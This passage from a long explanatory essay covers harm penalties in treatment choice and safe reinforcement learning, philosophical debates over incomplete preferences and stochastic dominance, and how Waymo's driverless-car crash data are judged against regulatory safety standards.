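But their agreement depends on everyone facing the same odds. Suppose all the allergic patients belong to a recognisable group that makes up 30% of the population. Half of that group is then allergic, so the improved risky treatment gives its members a 50% chance of survival. The gentle one gives them an 80% chance if the other traits are equally common in every group. They would refuse the risky treatment, and its higher overall recovery rate gives them no reason to accept it.

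It also matters whether a patient agrees to a risk or a doctor, or the doctor's software, accepts it for them. A person who would have recovered without treatment has lost something they already had, and can blame the treatment. I don't think this complaint is strong enough to justify the strict rule, because patients on the gentle treatment can complain too. Of all patients, 17% would die on the gentle treatment but survive on the improved risky one, while the reverse is true for 12%. Where patients can give informed consent, offering them both treatments seems better than banning the one with the higher survival rate.

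The choice of default also decides which treatment a do-no-harm rule would favour. If we count harm as we did when reproducing the figures of Beckers and colleagues, the gentle treatment now harms 17% and the improved risky one 15%, so the rule would favour the risky treatment even though the gentle one looks safer.

### Teaching a policy to avoid harm

A learned policy usually makes a series of decisions, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies a harm penalty at each one. The paper illustrates the trade-off between outcome and harm with four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but averaged over the two stages, half the patients do worse than they would have on medication. Using surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to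 a quarter.

Their method first estimates the probability that action $a$ gives patients in state $x$ a worse immediate outcome than a reference action $a'$. It then subtracts $\beta$ times that probability from each recorded outcome and trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the adjusted records. Here $\beta$ plays the role of $\lambda$, but the penalty depends on how often harm occurs, regardless of severity. A supplementary version penalises the expected loss instead. Both versions use only the outcome of the current step, so a treatment that makes a patient worse this month and much better next month still counts as harmful.

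The records contain only one outcome per patient at each step, so Li and colleagues assume that the two possible outcomes follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$. The harm rate is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the average outcome, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If action $a$ is better by half a standard deviation and the spreads are equal, the harm rate is 36% at $\rho = 0$ and 13% at $\rho = 0.9$. Li and colleagues acknowledge that data can't reveal $\rho$ and recommend trying several values. But the bell curve is a strong assumption as well. It implies that an action with a higher average never harms more than half of patients, whereas the bounds in the ten-episode example allow up to about 80% for an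 improvement of this size.

They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 monthly records. There were four drug combinations, one of which was the reference. The recorded treatment choices had an average outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 38.3%. A policy trained without a penalty did better on both, with an average outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 26.8%. The table gives the results for policies trained with a penalty at $\rho = 0$. The last two columns show the outcome minus $\beta$ times the harm rate.

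| $\beta$ | Outcome | Harm rate | Net score, trained with penalty | Net score, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% | 4.96 | 5.26 |
| 5 | 5.112 | 8.1% | 4.71 | 4.72 |
| 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% | 4.64 | 4.19 |

At $\beta = 5$, the penalty cut the harm rate by 70% and the outcome by 16%. Li and colleagues describe the results as markedly safer "without compromising primary therapeutic effectiveness", which is generous, since the policy lost about a third of the improvement over the recorded treatment. By the net score, the penalty was worthwhile only at $\beta = 7$. The net score is a rough check, because it averages over the states in the old records, and the new policy would lead patients into different ones.

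In their test of different correlations, the reported harm rate of the policy trained without a penalty is 26.8% at every value of $\rho$, although the formula makes harm depend on $\rho$. The test therefore seems to vary the correlation used in training without showing how much harm each policy would do if the true correlation were different.

The choice of reference action matters as much here as the choice of default did for the two treatments. A policy that always prescribed the reference combination would have a harm rate of zero, however badly its patients did. Li and colleagues also allow the reference to be a policy, such as current practice. The penalty then applies only where the new policy is likely to do worse than the reference for the same patient.

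## Two sealed boxes: whether it matters which state or person gets the better outcome

A harm penalty depends on which patient gets which outcome. First-order dominance ignores both this and which way a coin has to land for the better outcome to occur. Philosophers disagree about whether a comparison should ignore them. Their debate about chance often starts from a puzzle that Hare introduced in *Take the sugar* (2010).

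### A dollar in the right-hand box

Ryan Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* illustrates the puzzle with holidays. Nina can win a ski holiday or a beach holiday, and after thinking hard about both, she prefers neither to the other. But she isn't indifferent. If she were, an extra dollar on either holiday would make her prefer it. She prefers skiing plus $1 to skiing alone, but she doesn't prefer skiing plus $1 to the beach, or the beach plus $1 to skiing. Philosophers call preferences with gaps like this *incomplete*.

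A fair coin toss determines which of two vouchers goes into each of two sealed boxes. Someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box, and Nina may take one box home.

| Coin | Left-hand box | Right-hand box | Which does Nina prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Beach | Ski + $1 | Neither |
| Tails | Ski | Beach + $1 | Neither |

The left-hand box gives her an even chance of each holiday, and the right-hand box gives her the same chances plus a dollar. The right-hand box therefore has first-order dominance, but however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer its contents to those of the left-hand box. This differs from the opening example, where the Tails ticket lost on heads but made up for it on tails.

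This can't happen if preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If such a person doesn't prefer the right-hand prize in any state, she likes the left-hand prize at least as much in every state. The left-hand box is then at least as likely to reach any given level, so the right-hand box can't dominate it.

For the same reason, the puzzle can't arise when outcomes are single numbers, such as returns. Nina's holidays don't fit on such a scale. If skiing were worth $r$ to her, the beach would be worth $r$ too, since she prefers neither. Skiing plus a dollar would then be worth more than $r$, so she would prefer it to the beach, but she doesn't. Outcomes with several aspects, such as how long a patient lives and how much pain they are in, can also fail to fit on a single scale when there is no agreed rate of exchange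 between those aspects.

### Take the dollar, or take either box

The argument for the right-hand box is that a gamble is only as good as its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Nina has no reason to care whether her chance of skiing depends on heads or on tails. One can also fill the gaps in her preferences in every consistent way, giving each holiday a definite value $u$. Whichever values we choose,

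$$\tfrac12 u(\text{ski}+\$1) + \tfrac12 u(\text{beach}+\$1) > \tfrac12 u(\text{beach}) + \tfrac12 u(\text{ski}),$$

because each holiday is better with the dollar than without it. *Prospectism*, the view that Hare cautiously favours, requires Nina to choose the right-hand box because every way of filling the gaps agrees.

*Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield 2014) gives the best defence of the opposite answer. In its example, a donor wants to fund either 50 extra free meals a day for homeless people or an arts programme in a poor school, and neither use of the money is better than the other. The donor has to deliver the cash by car, and one charity's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would be glad of a lift.

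Prospectism requires the donor to drive east, but Schoenfield thinks that the donor may drive either way. The donor knows that neither outcome is better, because a lift is too small a benefit to make one donation better than the other. Expected value is a tool for getting good outcomes under uncertainty, and forbidding the donor to drive west can't lead to a better outcome. Schoenfield calls this an "expected-value fetish". A doctor who insisted on spinach over kale, when everyone knew that spinach was no healthier, would be making the same sort of mistake.

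Hare replies that every reason for driving west is also a reason for driving east, and the lift is an extra reason for driving east. Schoenfield answers that this depends on how we describe the reasons. "I might help the meals programme" counts in favour of both directions, but "I would help whichever charity is in the west" counts only in favour of west. She adds that people's intuitions about the case differ. Those who feel the donor must give the lift may be reacting to what driving past would show about the donor's character.

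### What an informed Nina would want

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue for the right-hand box. They argue against *statewise maximality*, which permits Nina not to prefer an option if there is no state in which she prefers its outcome. They consider two arguments for this principle.

One argument is that Nina may defer to her informed self. She knows that she wouldn't prefer the right-hand box if she could see into both, so she may adopt that attitude now. But people shouldn't always adopt the attitudes they would have with full information. Suppose one box holds a ski holiday, plus a dollar if a coin lands heads, and the other holds the same holiday, plus a dollar if it lands tails. Once Nina knew how the coin had landed, she would prefer the box with the extra dollar, but before the flip she should be indifferent. Similarly, someone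 who may bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet at all knows that one of the bets would turn out better than not betting, but betting can still be irrational. A defender of deference has to explain why it is reasonable to defer to one's informed self in the original puzzle but not in these cases.

The other argument is Schoenfield's, that choices between gambles should serve our preferences about final outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson agree, but they think that its most natural reading proves too much. If a state counts as neutral whenever Nina prefers neither outcome, then an option should win if she prefers it in one state and has no preference in the others. Now give her three boxes whose contents depend on the roll of a die:

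| Box | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ski + $1 | Beach | Ski |
| Second | Ski | Ski + $1 | Beach |
| Third | Beach | Ski | Ski + $1 |

On a roll of 1 or 2, Nina prefers the first box to the second, and on other rolls she has no preference between them, so she should prefer the first box. By the same reasoning, she should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. Her preferences would then form a circle, even though the three boxes offer identical chances. Ralf Bader, who also defended stochastic dominance for incomplete preferences, tried to make this objection in 2018. Francis and Gustafsson found that his example didn't quite produce a circle and supplied one that does.

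The circle of preferences refutes only a rule about what Nina *must* prefer. Schoenfield needs only the weaker claim that Nina *may* take either box, and permissions don't create such a circle. Francis and Gustafsson argue that the usual reason for the permission, if it were good, would also support the stricter rule.

They propose that choices can also serve final outcomes by responding to the considerations behind each preference. Suppose the prizes are careers, where law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. The first gamble gives law on heads and poetry on tails. The second gives poetry on heads and law on tails, and adds a dollar of salary either way. The two gambles offer the same fulfilment overall, but the second offers more money. On this view, anyone who cares about money and fulfilment has a reason to choose the second gamble and no overall reason against it. They say that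 someone who refuses because neither career is preferable overall has an "overall-ranking fetish", so each side accuses the other of caring about the wrong thing for its own sake.

Someone can also prefer one gamble to another without preferring any outcome of the first to any outcome of the second. Francis and Gustafsson imagine a choice between a job offer with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and days off at a steady rate would take the certain offer, yet might not prefer it to either of the other packages.

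Doody thinks prospectism has a worse problem. It can require Nina to take an option that can't turn out better and might turn out worse. Suppose the second box in the table has an extra dollar on rolls of 3 to 6, and even $2 is too little to settle her choice between the holidays. The second box now contains skiing, skiing plus $2 or the beach plus $1, while the first contains skiing, skiing plus $1 or the beach. The second box stochastically dominates the first, but Nina prefers the first on a roll of 1 or 2 and never prefers the second. It would be strange to call her irrational for choosing the first. Yet the argument from considerations still favours the second, because it gives her the same chance of each holiday and an average of $1 instead of 33 cents.

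### Swapping the holidays

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that Nina should prefer the right-hand box. Their argument uses an outcome worse than both holidays in every way, such as a week ill in bed. The three states are equally likely.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ski | Beach | Ill |
| 2 | Ill | Beach | Ski |
| 3 | Beach | Ill | Ski |
| 4 | Beach | Ski | Ill |

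Each row comes from the one above by swapping the illness with a holiday. Nina should be indifferent to each swap, because illness is plainly worse than either holiday, so incomplete preferences are not an issue and only the chances matter. If indifference carries over from one step to the next, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give illness in state 3, so by the *sure-thing principle* she can ignore that state. The gambles then differ only by a swap of skiing and the beach between two equally likely states, and she must be indifferent to that swap too.

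Nina is indifferent between the left-hand sealed box and a version of it with heads and tails swapped. In each state, the right-hand box gives the same holiday as the swapped version, plus a dollar. She therefore prefers the right-hand box to the swapped version, and so to the left-hand box.

To resist this, a defender of taking either box must reject the sure-thing principle, the assumption that preference and indifference carry over from step to step, or reasoning by chances even when outcomes are easy to compare. The sure-thing principle already has critics, because many people's choices between lotteries violate it. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory for preferences like Nina's can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints. Giving up statewise maximality seems the smallest loss in the two-box case, because Nina never ends up with a prize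 she likes less than the other one. The loss is greater in Doody's case. The puzzle disappears if incomplete preferences are never rational, a possibility Francis and Gustafsson leave open.

### From coin flips to people

The columns of the die table could also stand for three people who each get a holiday and have Nina's preferences. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, points out that many famous writers state the Pareto principle carelessly, requiring only that a change be better for someone and "not worse" for everyone else. With incomplete preferences, that version ranks options in a circle, as it did for the boxes. To avoid this, the principle has to require that the change be *at least as good* for everyone else.

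The argument for swapping outcomes is harder to transfer from states to people. Suppose Ann has 1 and Ben has 2, and a change gives Ann 3 and Ben 1. Under Patrick Suppes's *grading principle* (1966), this is an improvement even though Ben loses, because we can rearrange the old outcomes among the people before making an ordinary Pareto comparison. Swapping the old outcomes gives Ann 2 and Ben 1, and going from there to 3 and 1 helps Ann and hurts nobody.

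*Against Anonymous Pareto* (Fish 2018) calls this principle anonymous Pareto. For a fixed number of people, it is equivalent to first-order dominance across the population. Sorted from worst to best, the old outcomes are 1 and 2 and the new ones are 1 and 3, so the new list is at least as high in every position and higher in one.

The argument from impartiality has two steps. Ann and Ben matter equally, so (1, 2) and (2, 1), with Ann's outcome written first, are equally good. By ordinary Pareto, (3, 1) is better than (2, 1), so it is also better than (1, 2). Nina's argument had the same two steps, a swap and then an added dollar. But Nina had good reason to accept the swap because she gets the prize whichever way the coin lands, whereas Ben gets nothing from Ann's gain.

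Fish argues that the reasons people find ordinary Pareto so compelling are reasons to doubt the anonymous version. An ordinary Pareto improvement has moral considerations in its favour and none against it. But in the change from (1, 2) to (3, 1), Ben loses half of what he had, and he can reasonably object.

Fish also rejects the step from impartiality. If Ann's and Ben's welfare count equally, it doesn't follow that whatever is better than benefiting Ann is also better than benefiting Ben. Perhaps we may favour either of them without the two outcomes being exactly equal in value. If so, a small addition to one side needn't decide the matter, just as the dollar didn't for Nina. When one patient would gain twenty years of life and another twenty-one, many people feel that the extra year needn't decide whom to save. Some think a year is too trivial, and others think it can't outweigh the unfairness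 to the patient who would gain less. Francis, in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, warns that anonymity looks innocuous but is a powerful assumption that needs an argument. It is a common assumption in formal population ethics, sometimes made with little argument.

### Replies on behalf of the grading principle

Ben's objection depends partly on which outcome we treat as the starting point. If we started from (3, 1), Ann would lose 2 in the move to (1, 2), which is more than the 1 Ben loses in the opposite move. If neither has a prior right to what they have, it is unclear why Ben's loss should determine which outcome we choose.

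Fish replies that without prior claims we would still need some other reason to prefer (3, 1), and that not every theory of justice provides one. The worst-off person has 1 either way, and the change increases inequality. A follower of John Rawls, who held that inequalities must benefit the worst off, might reject the change. Someone who maximises expected utility would accept it, but would also prefer (3, 0) to (1, 1), a preference that anonymous Pareto doesn't support. For such a person, the principle is one consequence of caring about the total.

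But the point about inequality also counts against some ordinary Pareto improvements. Moving from (1, 2) to (1, 3) is one, and it increases inequality exactly as much as moving to (3, 1) does. Whoever rejects (3, 1) because of its inequality should therefore reject (1, 3) as well. More generally, any rule that scores outcomes will accept anonymous Pareto if the score doesn't depend on who gets what and rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses. Utilitarian rules meet both conditions, and so do many rules that give extra weight to the badly off.

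A rule that avoids large individual losses can pick an option that is worse at every position from worst-off to best-off. Suppose three people can have either (1, 2, 3) or (2.1, 3.1, 1.1). The second option leaves the third person 1.9 worse off than the first would. The first leaves each of the other two 1.1 worse off than the second would. A rule that minimises the largest loss therefore picks the first option, although its worst-off, middle and best-off positions are each 0.1 lower. Whoever ends up worst off could complain that the worst-off person would have had more under the second option.

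Fish's argument shows that a better distribution can involve a moral loss that an ordinary Pareto improvement doesn't, but it doesn't establish that (3, 1) is no better than (1, 2) overall. Someone can think the change is worth making and also that Ben is owed an explanation, or something more.

### Equal chances and compensation

If Ann and Ben each had an even chance of either place under both arrangements, both would prefer the change, because an even chance of 1 or 3 stochastically dominates an even chance of 1 or 2. But this holds only if the old places are drawn by lot as well. Suppose Ben is certain to have 2 under the old arrangement and only the new places are drawn by lot. He would then give up a certain 2 for an even chance of 1 or 3, which has the same average but more risk, so he will refuse if he is cautious. When Ben has the better place because of something lasting, such as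 his health or where he was born, he doesn't actually have an equal chance of being in Ann's place, even if he is asked to imagine it.

Even with a real lottery, it matters how we describe people. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out. Suppose a draw has already assigned Ann and Ben to the two places, but nobody has seen the result. Each has better prospects under the change when described as "Ann" or "Ben", but one of them is certain to lose 1 when described as "the person who would have had 2". Both kinds of description refer to real people, so we can't say whether the change worsens anyone's prospects until we decide which descriptions to use.

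Both people can end up better off if the winner actually compensates the loser. Ann gains 2 and Ben loses 1, so if she gives him 1.5, she ends up with 1.5 and he ends up with 2.5, each 0.5 more than before. If welfare can be transferred without waste, the winners from an anonymous Pareto improvement can always compensate the losers and still be better off, because rearranging outcomes leaves the total unchanged and the Pareto step then raises it.

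Once Ann pays Ben, however, the result is an ordinary Pareto improvement, and we no longer need the anonymous principle to justify it. If she could pay but doesn't, Ben still loses. Money can't make up for some losses, such as the death of an allergic patient. Compensation also requires knowing who lost, which we can't learn from the French job-counselling experiment.

### Better prospects for each person, but not for the total

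A change can satisfy Anonymous Pareto and still make Ben worse off. Conversely, a change can leave each person's prospects better or unchanged without giving the total a dominant distribution. For example, let $I$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under the baseline, Cleo gets $0.5(1 - I)$ and Dan gets $I$. Under the new policy, both get $I$.

| Coin | Cleo, baseline | Cleo, new policy | Dan, either policy | Total, baseline | Total, new policy |
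|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I = 0$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $I = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Cleo had an even chance of 0 or 0.5 and now has an even chance of 0 or 1, so her new prospects dominate her old ones. Dan's are unchanged. But the total changes from $0.5(1 + I)$, which has an even chance of being 0.5 or 1, to $2I$, which has an even chance of being 0 or 2. Neither total dominates the other, and a planner who badly wants to avoid a total of zero would keep the baseline.

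The problem arises because one coin decides both people's outcomes. Under the baseline, Cleo does well when Dan does badly, which keeps the total above 0. Under the new policy, they succeed or fail together. If each had a separate coin, the new policy would dominate, since the four equally likely totals would be 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 under the baseline and 0, 1, 1 and 2 under the new policy. Even with one coin, the new policy improves the distribution across people. Someone picked at random from the pair gets 0 half the time under either policy. The other half of the time, they always get 1 under the new policy but sometimes only 0.5 under the baseline.

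The baseline's total can't dominate in such a case. Better prospects for Cleo raise her average, and the expected total is the sum of everyone's averages, however their outcomes are linked, so it rises too, here from 0.75 to 1. There can be dominance in one comparison and not the other, but there can't be strict dominance in opposite directions.

A planner can still get odd results by permitting every option whose total no other option dominates. Add a third person, Eve, who gets nothing under either policy, and an option that gives all three people $I$. That option's total, $3I$, dominates the new policy's total, $2I$, so the planner forbids the new policy. The planner still permits the baseline, because its total is never below 0.5 and the other totals can be 0. Yet the new policy gives Cleo better prospects than the baseline does, and gives nobody worse ones.

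At least the further option is also permitted, and it is as good as the new policy for Cleo and Dan and better for Eve. But the planner no longer has that option if Eve can get only $(1 - 1/n)I$, where the planner may choose any whole number $n$. Each of these options has a total of $(3 - 1/n)I$, and the option with the next $n$ dominates it, so the planner has to rule out all of them and only the baseline remains. Ranking the options by expected total would avoid choosing the baseline, but there would still be no best option, because a larger $n$ always gives a slightly higher total.

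## Driverless cars: fewer injuries, different people injured

Regulators who license driverless cars face a choice like the planner's. They can ask whether total harm on the roads falls, or whether every group of road users is at least as safe as before. Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes data for a rough version of both comparisons.

### What the crash data show

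By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the cars' crash rates with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles on similar surface streets in the same areas. It takes the human rates from police records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

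| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes over the whole distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 357 |

The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Each crash counts once, under the worst injury to anyone involved, so a crash that hurts four people counts the same as a crash that hurts one.

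Waymo's rates are lower at both injury thresholds. This is a stronger result than a lower total, because a fleet could halve its injury crashes by avoiding minor ones and still cause more crashes with serious injuries. The figures don't establish first-order dominance, which would also require fatal crashes to be no more common. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful test. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite an American average of about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, three or four deaths would be expected if humans had driven Waymo's distance, too few to measure a reduction with any precision.

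Waymo reports 95% confidence intervals, and its overall reductions are statistically significant. But the 95% fall in serious crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. Waymo also leaves a crash's status as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, and counting three more crashes as serious would lower the reduction to 90%.

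The results by type of crash bear more directly on who gets hurt. The table covers crashes with any injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

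Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all have lower rates, so the data show no transfer of risk onto any of these groups. But the mix of crashes has changed a lot. Rear-end collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's. A type of crash takes up a larger share whenever its rate falls by a smaller percentage than the total, so Waymo's cars don't necessarily have more rear-end collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studies this mix for all companies that report driverless crashes in the United States. Its analysis needs no mileage figures, but without them it can't show whether any rate rose or fell.

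These categories are also broad. Children near schools or people in wheelchairs could be at greater risk even while pedestrians as a whole are much safer. Seven pedestrian crashes are far too few to check this.

### Compared with which drivers?

Peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo use the same approach. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that they found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and that in their later analysis by crash type over 56.7 million miles, collisions at intersections fell most. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an outside research institute funded by insurers, estimates a smaller reduction of 68% over about 50 million miles, counting all crashes serious enough for a police report, including those without injuries.

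Such a comparison can easily be unfair by accident. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human *crashes* by miles gives a much lower rate than dividing *vehicles in crashes* by miles. Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes, so it has to count human-driven vehicles the same way. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to police, and raises the benchmark for injury crashes accordingly. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such adjustment.

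A harder problem is that "human drivers" includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that 28% of road deaths involve driving under the influence, and that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old. If human drivers cause 100 deaths, 28 of them while drunk, and drunk driving makes up a negligible share of miles, then sober drivers would cause about 72 deaths over the same distance. A driverless fleet that caused 80 would be safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous than sober ones.

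The age of the cars being compared also matters. Koopman and Widen describe a possible "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes a new car safer but the computer driver cancels part of that gain by driving less safely than a person would. The car is still safer than the average human-driven car, which is older, but it would be safer with a person driving. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) criticizes Waymo for not comparing its cars with newer ones, but a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re did. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those of all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. A risk subsidy therefore can't explain much of the difference in claims, though an independent comparison would be better evidence.

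Waymo's published comparison also can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison understates the taxis' advantage if they do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share. CleanTechnica reports that a journal has accepted two new Waymo studies on time and location. Hawkins (2026), covering an earlier update at 170 million miles, reports that some safety advocates considered the data incomplete.

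### A better total or a better driver

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry proposed a standard called *positive risk balance*. The commission's second rule, which Koopman and Widen quote, says licensing is justifiable only if automation promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Its third rule accepts risks that technology can't remove, as long as the overall balance is positive. Kauffmann, Fahrenkrog and colleagues (2022) write in *Positive risk balance* that the European Commission and an international technical report also call for evidence of such a balance before launch.

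This standard compares total expected harm under two ways of driving, so it can accept a change that hurts more pedestrians. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommends that no category of road user should face a greater risk, even if total harm falls. This is close to requiring an ex-ante Pareto improvement, but for categories of road user instead of individuals.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a phrase that echoes the country's existing law on careless driving. The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles. A fleet that was only safer than the average driver, with drunk drivers counted in that average, could make the roads safer and still be less safe than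 careful and competent drivers.

The Act became law in May 2024, but the full system depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to have the system in force in the second half of 2027 and would allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026.

Neither the German nor the British standard requires a vehicle to do at least as well as a human driver in every incident. A careful and competent driver is a more demanding comparison than an average one, but an automated vehicle with a better overall record than careful drivers can still hit someone a careful driver would have avoided.

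### Fewer injuries, but more among pedestrians

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, object that a better total can hide that risk has shifted onto vulnerable people or that the cars drive negligently. In one of their hypothetical cases, deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but the rest all happen because driverless cars roll through stop signs. They consider a better total, or "positive risk balance", necessary but not sufficient.

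Suppose driverless cars replace human drivers in a town of 10,000 people, where 2,000 people only walk and 8,000 only travel by car.

| | Injured per year, human drivers | Injured per year, driverless cars | Risk per person, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers | 10 | 30 | 0.5% → 1.5% |
| Car users | 90 | 20 | 1.125% → 0.25% |
| Everyone | 100 | 50 | 1% → 0.5% |

The change meets the standard of positive risk balance. If we record only whether each person gets hurt, the new distribution of outcomes across the town's population also first-order dominates the old one. But a walker's risk triples, so the change isn't an ex-ante Pareto improvement. It would be one if everyone walked and rode in cars equally often, because with the same injury counts each person's yearly risk would fall from 1% to 0.5%. To judge a transfer of risk, a regulator therefore needs to know how much the people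 whose risk falls in one activity overlap with those whose risk rises in another.

The figures also give a minimum and maximum for the number of people the change harms. Of the 30 injured walkers, at most 10 would have been hurt with human drivers, so at least 20 are new victims. Among car users, there could be anywhere from 0 to 20 new victims. Overall, driverless cars injure between 20 and 50 people a year who would otherwise have been unhurt, and spare between 70 and 100. As with the French job seekers, we can tell from a group's worse average outcome that some people in it lost, but not which ones.

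A supporter of the driverless cars can reply that keeping human drivers would spare the walkers 20 injuries but cause 70 more among car users, who can object too. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This reply is strong when the only options are to accept the cars as they are or ban them, but a company can usually also change how they drive. If slowing down near crossings brought the walkers' injuries back to 10 and left the car users' at 20, the total would fall to 30 and neither group would be worse off than with human drivers. Koopman and Widen expect people to object most to repeated harm that the company could have prevented at reasonable cost.

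It also matters who benefits from the risk. IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, from a Japanese traffic research association, compares two hypothetical companies whose cars cause 94 deaths per company. The first company's cars kill 10 occupants and 84 people outside, and the second's kill 1 occupant and 93 people outside. A buyer might prefer the second company's car for self-protection, but the association suggests that the first may be fairer, because the car endangers people who have nothing to do with it.

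A strict rule against raising any group's risk is hard to apply because someone has to choose the groups. Koopman and Widen's examples include road workers, children, elderly people, cyclists and people with darker skin. Regulators who check only a few groups may miss a real transfer of risk, but if they check enough groups, some will appear to do worse by chance. Naming the groups in advance and requiring strong evidence for each would help, though collecting enough data on small groups may take many years. The present distribution of risk may also be unfair, and the European report recommends that automated vehicles help correct existing inequalities between road users.

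Koopman and Widen's objection about negligence applies even if no group's risk goes up. A person who has saved a thousand lives is still guilty if they commit a homicide, and they argue that a computer driver with a good record should get no exemption either. Supporters of a test based on total harm can accept this, because regulators can license a fleet that lowers total harm while courts hold its manufacturer liable for a particular crash. Koopman and Widen also want manufacturers to bear that responsibility. Their objection shows that a good average doesn't excuse a negligent crash, but not that regulators should stop measuring averages.

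They want companies to count every crash, because otherwise a company whose cars brake erratically could have twice as many rear-end collisions and blame them all on the drivers behind. Waymo does count every crash. They also want a separate comparison of crashes in which the automated vehicle was at fault. Waymo doesn't provide one, saying that fault is a legal question, and points instead to its low rate of insurance claims.

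Dangerous driving may also not show up in the injury figures. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 because its cars had been passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo had finished installing the fix, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, announced on November 9, 2026 that it was reviewing whether the fix worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March 2026.

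In Waymo's injury data, no type of road user has a higher injury rate than under human drivers, so the lower limit on new victims is zero, though there may be some. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024. If the benchmark is right, the cars avoided between 841 and 1,024 crashes that human drivers would have had, and human drivers would have avoided anywhere from none to all of Waymo's 183. Finding out which ones requires evidence about individual crashes.

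### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the camera footage. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of that car, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car, empty after just dropping off a passenger, was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

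Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that Waymo also cited its "peer-reviewed model", which predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of an impact at 6 mph. The NTSB account confirms the speed of 17 mph but gives no impact speed or comparison with a human driver.

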